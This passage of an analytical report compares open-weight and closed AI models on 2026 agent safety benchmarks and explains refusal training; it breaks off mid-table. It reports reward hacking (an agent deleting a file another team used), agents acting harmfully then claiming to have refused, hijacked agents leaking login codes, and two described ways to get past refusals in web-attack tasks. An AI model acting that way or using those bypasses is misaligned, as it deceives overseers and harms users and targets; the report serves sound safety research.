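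Wang and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance the developer accounts for in a larger set of models, using two tests other than AgentHarm. The first measured how often a model blackmailed someone or leaked information in a fictional scenario, and the second was their chat test of forbidden questions. They ranked 33 models from seven developers and again adjusted for the two knowledge tests. The developer accounted for 51% of the variance in the first test and 67% in the second, compared with 19% expected by chance. Correcting for the number of developers reduces these figures to 34% and 57%. When they removed one developer at a time, the corrected figure ranged from 27% to 39% in the first test and from 41% to 69% in the second, so the pattern does not depend on any single company. Neither test uses direct requests to an agent, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading the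 differences as causal.

Some studies compare open and closed models without controlling for the developer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found that 11 closed models abstained correctly 9.4 percentage points more often than six open-weight models (p = 0.037). All 11 closed models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the result is closer to a comparison of those three companies with a handful of others than to 17 independent observations.

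Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked models about protein design in chat for *RefusalBench*. They estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for all the others. The 95% interval was 15 to 30 when they grouped the answers by prompt, but 6 to 78 when they grouped them by model. The second interval is wider because the thousands of Anthropic answers came from only four models, and more answers from the same models add little information about the developer. The remaining models showed no clustering by developer.

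*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, calls the open-closed distinction "a poor predictor of safety" and says that alignment strategies matter far more, as the practice hypothesis would predict. The closed models it tested refused more often than the open ones (58.2% against 44.0%), but when models did answer, harm scores were similar for the two groups and varied widely within each. That variation supports the first claim, but testing the second would require measuring each developer's alignment strategy, which a comparison by openness does not do.

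### A developer's name is not its safety practice

The AgentHarm calculations have the same limit, because a high developer share could come from anything a company's models have in common. For example, a company may run the same API-layer filter around all its closed models. Weidener and colleagues interpret their Anthropic result as an effect of the whole service rather than of the weights alone, because 99.8% of the refusals cited safety policy.

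Refusal rates can differ widely between models from the same company. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests so plainly harmful that any well-trained model should refuse them, and gave each one to every model five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused all 75 times, while the company's GPT-5.4 Mini refused eight times.

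## What do tests of 2026 models show, within each group and between them?

Tests from 2026 show wide differences among open-weight models and among closed ones. Closed models did better on average in several tests that included both groups. Most of that advantage comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while closed models from Google and xAI often score no better than open-weight ones. However, most of these tests measured carelessness, cheating or resistance to attack, not willingness to carry out plainly harmful requests.

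### Fifteen open-weight models on the same requests

In Arena's December 2026 test, 15 open-weight models received 735 harmful requests. The least compliant was Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, which complied in 3.6% of runs, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 8.4%. The most compliant was M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, at 44.2%, 凤凰网 reports. The average across all 15 models was 15%, or about 13% without M3.1 Flash.

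Differences of this size are too large to be due to chance. Each model went through 3,675 runs, and even if the five runs of each request counted as one, the standard errors of the two lowest scores would be about 0.7 and 1.0 points.

All 15 models have public weights, so openness explains none of the 41-point range. The developer's country doesn't explain it either, since models from two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, are 36 points apart. Training is a plausible explanation, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Arena's graders judged whether the agent helped, so some of Inkling 2 Small's low score may come from failed attempts rather than refusals.

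Agents complied with 18.9% of requests for help with scams and 11.6% of those for help with cyberattacks. This may be because a scam consists mostly of ordinary actions, such as writing a friendly email, while a request to break into a server is easier to identify as harmful. Developers may also have trained their models harder against cyberattacks.

### What repeated attempts and first moves reveal

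MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts for 68.3% of requests, against the average of 28.8%. Comparing this with its rate for single runs shows how consistent the model is. If every run of M3.1 Flash had been an independent draw with a 44.2% chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once with

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 95%

of the requests. In fact it refused or failed all five times on nearly a third of them. On the remaining requests it complied in about 65% of runs (44.2 / 68.3), or slightly more than three times in five. Its behaviour therefore depended heavily on the request. A user who gets a refusal can sometimes get help by asking again, but for many requests asking again changes nothing.

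Arena also sorted the runs by what the agent did first. Agents that began with a tool call went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, and those that began with text complied in 2.1%. If x is the share of runs that began with a tool call, the overall rate of about 15% implies

26.9x + 2.1(1 − x) = 15,

so x is about 0.52. Roughly half the runs began with a tool call, and that half produced more than nine in ten of the compliant runs.

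The runs that began with text include every request the agent refused immediately, because a refusal is itself text. The most compliant models may also be the quickest to use tools on any request, harmful or not. The 2% compliance rate in runs that began with text therefore doesn't establish that making an agent write before it acts would cut compliance to 2%. Testing that would mean running the same model twice on the same requests and requiring a written reply first in only one of the runs.

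In about 38% of all runs, the agent began with a tool call but did not comply in the end. In some of these runs, it must have looked something up, found a reason to stop and refused.

Arena calls this ranking a preview. No person followed up on the agents' replies, and the results so far compare open-weight models only with each other. Arena plans to test GPT, Claude and Gemini with the same method.

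### Closed models asked to attack websites

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* covers seven closed models and one open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan asked agents to look for weaknesses in websites and, in most tasks, exploit them. All eight models ran in the same agent software, OpenAI's Codex. The researchers tested only American companies' models because the targets were American power, water, health and transport organisations.

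The task had three versions. In the simple version, the agent faced a bare dummy page with one weakness, shown under a real organisation's address. In the realistic version, the agent reached the organisation's actual website through a proxy that inserted fake pages with the same weaknesses. The agent's instructions in this version described a "scoped security assessment" with rules of engagement and allowed attacks only on the inserted pages. In the live version, the agent visited nine unmodified websites and planned an assessment without attacking anything. The table gives refusal rates.

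| Model | Weights | Simple pages | Realistic sites with a stated scope | Live sites, planning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | Closed | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
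| Nemotron Super 120B | Open | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

On the realistic sites, six of the eight models almost never refused, and five of those six are closed. The two that did refuse are both from OpenAI. On the simple pages, six closed models refused at least 70% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved much more like Nemotron than like the other closed models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused everything on the simple pages and nothing on the realistic sites, although the weaknesses were the same. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the stated scope and rules of engagement, which they describe as one of two universal ways to get around these models' refusals. The other is to disguise a real website as a test server on the user's own computer, which the models usually took for a development environment.

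Failure to recognize real sites was not the main reason models carried out harmful tasks on the undisguised sites. The researchers showed each model the start of its own transcript, up to the first page it had fetched, and asked whether the site was real. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified 85% of the realistic sites and 95% of the live ones as production systems, yet it had refused none of those tasks. When asked why they had gone ahead on live sites, models cited a defensive purpose in 69% of their explanations, though the instructions had never mentioned one.

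Whether these agents did anything wrong is debatable, because a security professional and an attacker could give the same instructions, including the scope, and the agent cannot reliably check who has permission. The researchers argue that agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, but concede that there is no consensus on what an agent should refuse in this field.

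In the paper's scoring, refusing a simple page lowers a model's "utility" score, because the page is a dummy and a security team could have a good reason to test it. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest utility, 74%, largely because it seldom refuses, which the researchers also count as a risk. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) deals with this problem by also scoring models on whether they answer harmless requests. The web attack tasks are therefore useful for comparing how models respond to identical instructions, but they provide little evidence about plainly harmful requests.

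These results are even weaker evidence about openness. Nemotron, the only open-weight model of the eight, refused least on the simple pages, but it would rank last by chance one time in eight. It also produced malformed tool calls and stopped early on some tasks, so it was a weak agent in general.

### Closed models on other harmful requests

Closed models differ just as much when the request has no legitimate use. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI asked three of them to persuade people in favour of harmful things, such as committing violence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried when the topic was indisputably harmful. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all the requests, including ones about mass murder and torture, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35% of them.

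This test involved persuasive writing and no tools, so it can't show how the models would behave as agents. But it is evidence that a company's newer model can be more likely to comply with harmful requests than its predecessor, even if the company never releases the weights. In 2025, FAR.AI ran the same kind of test on twelve open and closed models. Only two were more compliant on these topics than Gemini 3 Pro, and both were small closed models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

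FAR.AI also found that the safeguards of four closed models differed in strength. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it cost less than $300 to break the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests.

Even the closed models that refuse most in conversation may refuse little when they control a machine. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September 2026 test by the group Robocurve. Two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and a third model, MolmoAct2, controlled real robot arms and were repeatedly asked to do five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If each model had a third of the trials, the two closed models together refused at most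 22 of 200, or 11%.

Counting explicit refusals is a narrow measure, because a robot arm can fail at a dangerous task even if the model never refused it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Nakao and Takemoto's test of a simulated hospital robot, in which the median closed model violated medical ethics in under a quarter of cases. The two tests used different models, tasks and ways of counting, so a low compliance rate in one robot test may not mean a low rate in another.

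### Which agents know when to stop?

*AgentAbstain* is one of the few 2026 tests with enough models from both groups to compare them. Its 263 tasks come in pairs that share the same tools and nearly the same instructions. In one version the agent should do the task, and in the other a single change means it should stop or ask. For example, in one version the agent is told to copy a file of notes into an archive folder. In the other, it is told to then permanently delete everything in the user's documents folder, which few users would want it to do without checking first.

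The benchmark changes tasks in eight ways. Some changes make the request unclear or contradictory, and others remove or break a tool or plant conflicting evidence. A program checks whether the agent took the action it should have avoided, and GPT-5.4 judges from the final reply whether the agent declined. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero on the measure that requires getting both halves of a pair right.

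Closed models correctly held back in 62.4% of the cases where they should have held back, and open-weight models did so in 53.1%. The two groups were about equally good at their assigned tasks (81.2% for closed models and 79.6% for open-weight ones), so a general difference in skill does not explain the gap. Small models might explain the gap in the hospital robot study, but they do not explain this one, because none of the six open-weight models is small.

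The published scores allow a breakdown by developer.

| Developer | Weights | Models | Held back correctly, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 3 | 70.3% | 65.6–79.0% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 6 | 61.1% | 44.2–69.8% |
| Google | Closed | 2 | 54.5% | 43.6–65.4% |
| Z.AI | Open | 1 | 61.8% | |
| OpenAI | Open | 1 | 59.5% | |
| Moonshot AI | Open | 1 | 52.0% | |
| MiniMax | Open | 1 | 50.1% | |
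| DeepSeek | Open | 2 | 47.5% | 42.8–52.1% |

Google's average is about the same as the open-weight group's, and Anthropic's is far higher than any other company's. The gap between closed and open-weight models shrinks from 9.4 points to 6.4 without Anthropic, and to 6.6 without DeepSeek. Removing any one company does not reverse the gap, whereas removing Mistral reversed it in both AgentHarm datasets.

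Openness also predicts these scores better than it predicted AgentHarm's. It accounts for 21% of the variance, against 6% expected by chance. If OpenAI's open and closed models count as one group, the developer accounts for 51%, against 38% expected by chance. Openness is the more useful predictor in this dataset. For the 14 models that share a developer with another model, predictions based on openness are off by 7.8 points on average, compared with 9.3 for predictions based on the developer and 9.2 for predictions that use neither.

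That supports the openness hypothesis, but only slightly. Openness predicts better than the developer's name by 1.5 points across 14 models, and much of that advantage is due to Google, whose two models are 22 points apart and therefore predict each other badly. The statistical evidence for a gap between the two groups is also modest. Of the four overall measures compared, only the one for holding back reached the usual threshold of p below 0.05. For getting both halves of a pair right, p was 0.098.

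The larger difficulty is that nobody in these tasks asks for help with a crime. The closed models' biggest lead, 17.7 points, was on tasks with broken tools, where the right response is to report the failure instead of making up a result. The paper labels these category figures as scores for holding back, but they match its averages for getting both halves of a pair right.

Two categories are more closely related to harm. In the first, the request has drastic and irreversible consequences, like the instruction to delete every document. Closed models got both halves right in 41.3% of these pairs and open-weight models in 27.5%. Excluding DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 6.7%, would narrow the gap from 13.8 points to about 10. In the second, the agent discovers a risk while working, such as a security restriction on a record. Closed models scored 60.8% and open-weight models 45.8%.

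Comparing *AgentAbstain* with Arena's results suggests that caution and refusal are separate traits. Moonshot AI's and MiniMax's models scored within two points of each other in *AgentAbstain* but 36 points apart in Arena's test. Arena tested newer versions, so changes between releases may explain some of the difference, but it would be risky to predict results on one test from results on the other.

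Closed models also sometimes act first and refuse afterwards. In 115 runs of *AgentAbstain*, an agent did what it should have avoided and then claimed to have refused. OpenAI's models made up about a third of those tested but produced 59 of these runs, more than half. Closed models did this in 3.0% of runs and open-weight models in 1.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The closed models also ran in their own developers' agent software, while the open-weight models ran in a program called OpenClaw. The gap remained when the researchers ran four of the models in different software.

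### Did open models fare worst in Gray Swan's tracker?

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that reports on 78 models, covers 17 benchmarks, and labels each model's weights as open or closed. Whitehead's article appeared a day later, with a headline in which open models fared worst. The headline is right about only some of the tracker's results, and none of those results measures how often an agent carries out a plainly harmful direct request.

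Two of the main benchmarks concern chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan tries to bypass the safeguards of 54 models over one or more turns of conversation and records how often it succeeds. The attacks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological ones, and against Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% and 6.2%. Neither benchmark tests direct requests or agents using tools.

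Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, came last in Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, in which people tried to break 24 models. Attempts against it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The same Nvidia model did badly in the tracker's test of prompt injection, where hidden instructions from a third party mislead an agent. Attackers had a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). These results cover only one model from one company, so they are weak evidence about open models in general.

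The tracker's main test of agents without an attacker measures cheating, also known as reward hacking. Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often the agent exploits a loophole in the goal or does something unacceptable to reach it. In one run, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Models | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
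|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The two worst models in this test are closed. The headline would be more accurate if it described typical models, since at least nine of the 16 closed models cheated less than every open-weight one. Faisal notes that the seven best all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The closed models' range of 62 points is more than twice that of the open-weight ones. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little.

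Gray Swan's front-page results do not establish whether agents that cheat on ordinary tasks are also more willing to help criminals. An agent may cheat because its training rewarded finishing tasks by any means, yet still refuse to write a phishing email.

### Has a gap opened since 2024?

Closed models now do better on average than open-weight models in more of the tests that include both groups than they did in 2024. In AgentHarm's original comparison, open-weight models did about 8 points worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2026 tests, they did about 41 points worse when acting as hospital robots and 9 points worse at stopping when they should, and they cheated more than most closed models. Exceptions include *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, which found no consistent separation between the groups.

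It is harder to say whether the gap has grown, because these tests did not give the same harmful tasks to both generations of models. The best clue comes from *AgentAbstain*, which included GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. GPT-4o held back correctly in 44.2% of cases, less often than five of the six open-weight models. OpenAI's five newer closed models scored between 60.7% and 69.8%, higher than every open-weight model except Z.AI's GLM-5, which beat two of them. So at least one company's closed models have moved from below the open-weight average to above it.

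Progress has not been steady in either group. GPT-5.5 held back less often than GPT-5. DeepSeek's score fell from 52.1% with V3.2 to 42.8% with V4 Pro, even though the newer model was better at completing tasks. Some of the current gap may therefore come from open-weight developers making their models more skilled while letting them become less cautious.

Most of the closed group's advantage comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They had the lowest cheating rates and almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, and Anthropic's were the best at stopping when they should. Google's record is much more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Claude Opus 4.7 for the highest overall score in *AgentAbstain*, and the newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any other model, Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every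 request for harmful persuasion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few of the simple web attacks. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated more than any of the four open-weight models.

Someone who knew only that a new model was closed would have to guess a result somewhere between these companies' results, and would often be far off. The label is most useful as a rough sign that the model may come from OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be much less useful if other companies released a larger share of closed models, or if OpenAI and Anthropic published the weights of models trained the same way.

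Arena's planned test of closed models will be more informative, because it uses direct requests that a model should refuse. Open-weight models comply with only 15% of these requests on average, so the rate for closed models can be at most 15 points lower, even if they never comply. Inkling 2 Small and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which both have public weights, differ by 41 points.

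## What happens when one developer releases both open and closed models?

Two tests that ran open and closed models from the same company as agents gave conflicting results. OpenAI's open-weight model was about as cautious as its closed ones, while Google's open-weight models violated medical ethics far more often than its closed ones. Few same-company comparisons test models as agents, which is the central gap in the evidence on openness.

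### What sibling models can show

Comparing open and closed models from the same company avoids the nesting problem in the AgentHarm data. These sibling models usually share data, staff and safety policies, so a difference between them is less likely to come from the company's general habits. The table gives invented compliance rates for two companies that each release both kinds.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
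|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10% | 15% |
| Company B | 50% | 55% |

Each row compares open and closed models from the same company, and each column compares different companies' models with the same openness. In this example, openness adds 5 points and the company adds 40, so knowing the company would help a forecaster much more. If openness were the better predictor, the gaps would be large across rows and small down columns. Someone who had tested only A's closed model and B's open one would see a 45-point gap and couldn't tell how much of it came from openness and how much from the company.

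Models from the same developer also differ when openness stays the same. DeepSeek published the weights of both V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which tested them in chat, V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 0.33% of plain harmful requests and Speciale to 11.67%. With prompts designed to get round refusals, the rates were 9.6% and 45.3%. Closed models and agents show similar differences. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November 2026, and Gray Swan found that they cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs, respectively. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test of twelve agent models, found large variation within families, including a 23-point gap in how safely tasks ended, and attributes much of it to each model's own training. A ten-point gap between one open model and one closed model from the same developer is therefore weak evidence that openness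 matters.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss in chat

OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares them with two of the company's closed models, o4-mini and the older GPT-4o. The open models are fairly comparable to o4-mini. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, another closed reasoning model, and reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the training data. The larger model came close to o4-mini at coding and tool use, so a difference in general ability is not a serious concern when comparing those two.

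The most useful safety test in the card has long, realistic conversations. A language model checks whether the answers break OpenAI's policies, and the table gives the share of answers that don't break them.

| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and threats | 83.2% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
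| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Average of all 11 types | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% |

Both open models have higher average scores than either closed one. The larger open model did better than o4-mini on nine of the 11 types, tied on one and did worse only on violent wrongdoing. When OpenAI added known tricks for getting round refusals, each open model stayed within about two points of o4-mini. OpenAI ran these tests itself and graded them by its own policies, which could bias the results in favour of its models over a competitor's but should not favour one OpenAI model over another.

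The open models were clearly worse at following the operator's instructions over the user's. A company that builds an agent usually writes its rules in a system message, which the model should follow even if the user objects. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The closed model, o4-mini, resisted 91.7% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78.0% and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%. OpenAI says it does not know why the open models did worse. This could matter a lot for an agent, because a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" is only useful if users can't get the model to break it.

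These results all come from chat, and chat results are poor predictors of how agents behave, as GPT-4o showed in the browser test by Kumar and colleagues. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to browse, run code and call other programs, but the model card gives no refusal rates for harmful tasks that involve tools.

### OpenAI's open and closed models as agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested gpt-oss-120b and closed OpenAI models as agents. They built more than 50 working imitations of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. A program checks the state of the service to see whether the harm occurred, for example whether money left an account. "Direct" attacks come from the user, and "indirect" attacks use prompt injection.

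An agent built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did what the attacker wanted in 70.0% of one set of direct attacks, and it resisted less well than OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.2 in the same agent software. The 70.0% figure probably covers only part of the benchmark, since the highest overall rate for direct attacks was 59.6%, for an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are easier to misuse directly, and the comparison with GPT-5.2 suggests that this can also be true of models from the same company.

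That comparison has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5.2 came out four months after gpt-oss. Second, an automated attacker had refined the attacks against a stand-in agent, so the results partly measure resistance to skilled manipulation rather than to plain requests. On indirect attacks in a web browser, the open and closed models had nearly the same results, at 41.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 42.9% for GPT-5.4, but those attacks involve harm that the user never asked for.

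In *AgentAbstain*, OpenAI's one open-weight model held back correctly almost as often as the company's six closed models did on average, with a gap of 1.6 points. Leaving out GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, widens the gap to 5 points. Both gaps are much smaller than the 26-point range among the closed models.

### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Among comparisons of one developer's open and closed models, Nakao and Takemoto's test of a simulated hospital robot provides the strongest evidence for the openness hypothesis. Google's open-weight Gemma models violated medical ethics 36 points more often than its closed Gemini models, and about as often as Alibaba's Qwen models. On this test, knowing that a Google model was open would have helped predict its behavior far more than knowing that Google made it.

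Only this test and *AgentAbstain* let us compare the gap between a developer's open and closed models with the gap between developers. The developer columns below show the difference between the highest and lowest developer averages. In the hospital test, the closed models are Claude, Gemini and GPT, and the open ones are Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

| Test | Siblings | Gap between siblings | Range across closed developers | Range across open developers |
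|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain* | OpenAI | 1.6 points | 15.8 points | 14.3 points |
| Hospital robot | Google | 36 points | 23 points | 18 points |

The developer matters much more than openness in *AgentAbstain*, but openness matters more in the hospital test. The hospital test deserves more weight because only it used harmful instructions.

But Gemma is a poor match for Gemini. Google makes Gemma small enough to run on modest hardware, and does not publish the size of its Gemini models. If the size effect that Nakao and Takemoto found among open-weight models held for Gemini, the Gemini models would have to be about 3.6 standard deviations larger than Gemma for size alone to explain the 36-point gap. That difference is huge, but perhaps possible for Google's largest models, and newer release dates could account for part of the gap. The result is evidence for the openness hypothesis,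 but it can't separate the effect of open weights from that of small size.

### Mistral, Alibaba and Meta

Mistral may provide a third pair of open and closed models. In the AgentHarm rerun by Wang and colleagues, Mistral Large had the same harm score as the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B, far above the average for Meta's open models. If they ran the closed first version of Mistral Large, the equal scores would be good evidence for the practice hypothesis. Version 2 has open weights, so if they ran that one, the result doesn't compare an open model with a closed one.

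Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models and keeps others closed, and Meta followed its open Llama models with closed ones called Muse. Tests often include only a developer's open models or only its closed ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, for instance, tested one Qwen model, one Llama model and two Gemini models, but no Gemma, gpt-oss or Muse, so its 12 agents don't include both an open and a closed model from any one developer. Comparing Alibaba's open and closed models would be more informative than comparing Llama with Muse, because Llama and Muse belong to different generations.

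None of these results compare a closely matched open and closed pair, run as agents, on plainly harmful direct requests like AgentHarm's. The gpt-oss models and o4-mini would have suited such a test well. The most closely matched models from the same developer have only chat results, and the largest gap is between models that differ in much more than openness.

### US government tests of Chinese open models

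The other half of the comparison is between open models from different developers, and a US government evaluation comes close to making it. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models against four American reference models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss. The department presented it as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, so the results group gpt-oss with the American closed models rather than with DeepSeek's open ones.

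With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. If gpt-oss was one of the four American models tested and each model counted equally, it complied with at most 32% of the requests, the rate it would have if the other three refused everything. The gap between the two developers' open models would then be at least 62 points, which openness cannot explain because both models are open.

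This was a chat test, however, and it measured resistance to a trick. The agent part of the evaluation tested hijacking, a form of prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one task, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

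CAISI's later work provides less evidence about open models from different countries. Its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking used gpt-oss again, but as a reference for capability. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American models in the safeguard tests were all closed. Among the Chinese open models tested, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and tricks best. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though still many more than the American ones.

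In chat, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. As an agent, it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with up to 300 messages per task. The agent tasks were not framed as openly malicious, so this is not a clear case of harmful compliance. CAISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also failed to prevent this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) met little resistance from the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro when it tested their hacking skills.

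### Other differences between siblings

Even well-matched open and closed models from the same developer differ in more than their licences. The open model is often smaller than the company's best closed model, and the two may come out months apart or serve different purposes. For example, the gpt-oss models handle only text, and OpenAI designed them for other companies to build into their own agents.

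A developer may also train an open model more cautiously because it cannot recall the model after release. OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that, once the model was released, attackers could retrain it to remove its refusals, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. Before the release, OpenAI trained a deliberately harmful version to see how dangerous the model could become. Such caution could explain why gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini in chat, but so could four months of progress in training methods.

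Other companies may do the reverse and put less safety work into a small open model than into the closed model their main business depends on. In both cases, openness influences the developer's decisions, which change how the model behaves. The practice hypothesis therefore predicts similar behavior from a developer's open and closed models only if the developer trained them alike. If Google gave Gemma less refusal training than Gemini, the 36-point gap would fit both hypotheses, and a forecaster who knew only which model was open would still have predicted the gap fairly well.

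The provider's filters are another difference between open and closed models, and a tester can remove this one. For its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models through their providers' services with the filters on, and the Chinese models on its own servers without any. Artificial Analysis does the same in its Safety Index, to imitate what a motivated attacker would face. This is a sensible way to compare what people can use, but it counts the filters' refusals as the closed model's own. CAISI also had versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without those filters, which it used to measure capability. Running harmful requests on such versions would show how much of the closed models' advantage comes from training.

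## Which training choices change how often an agent complies?

Training a model on harmful agent tasks paired with refusals can raise its refusal rate by tens of percentage points, while training it only to be a better agent makes it complete more harmful tasks. Researchers have shown both effects by testing a single model before and after the training. This avoids the main problem with comparing finished models, which is that they differ in size, age and data as well as in safety training. The evidence is less direct for training a model to reason before it acts and for teaching it values.

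### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It doesn't learn to refuse harmful requests reliably at this stage, so the developer has to train it to refuse them afterwards, usually in three steps.

In the first step, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make these responses more probable. The developer also decides how much the refusals count relative to the helpful answers. Counting refusals more makes the model harder to trick but may make it worse at ordinary tasks.

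In the second step, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. If the request was for a threatening letter, the better answer would be the refusal. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Direct preference optimization, which *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes as a simplification, skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

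The third step is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a request, the reward model or another grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For an agent, one attempt can be a series of tool calls, so the grader can penalize a harmful action even if the final message looks harmless.

### Why chat examples may not reach tool calls

From a chat example, the model learns to write a sentence such as "I can't help with that" instead of harmful text. An agent given a harmful task can also call a tool. If all the training examples are chat, none of them shows the model declining to call one.

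Anthropic thinks this happened with its Claude 4 models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of the reinforcement learning meant to make Claude 4 harmless used conversations without tools. They later took harmful requests from this kind of training, kept their wording, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were no use for the requests. Claude then improved somewhat faster on tests of its behavior as an agent.

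Refusals learned in chat sometimes carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers. The training included no tool calls. They then gave each model a web address and a harmful request, and checked whether the model fetched the page.

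Training reduced the share of harmful requests that led to a fetch by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three of the seven models, which still fetched the page for about 95% or more of the harmless requests. It damaged the other four: two stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one fetched only 81% of the harmless pages. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, using the same settings for all seven, so better settings might have worked for some of these four. Even the three successful models still fetched pages for many harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from about 70% to 51%.

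### What changes inside a model when tools appear

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* helps to explain why refusals learned in chat can fail. The researchers gave AgentHarm's harmful requests to eight open-weight models under several conditions. These included giving the model no tools, showing it the tools but telling it to reply in words, and telling it to carry out the task with the tools. The table gives refusal rates.

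| Model | No tools | Tools visible, reply in words | Tools visible, carry out the task |
|---|---|---|---|
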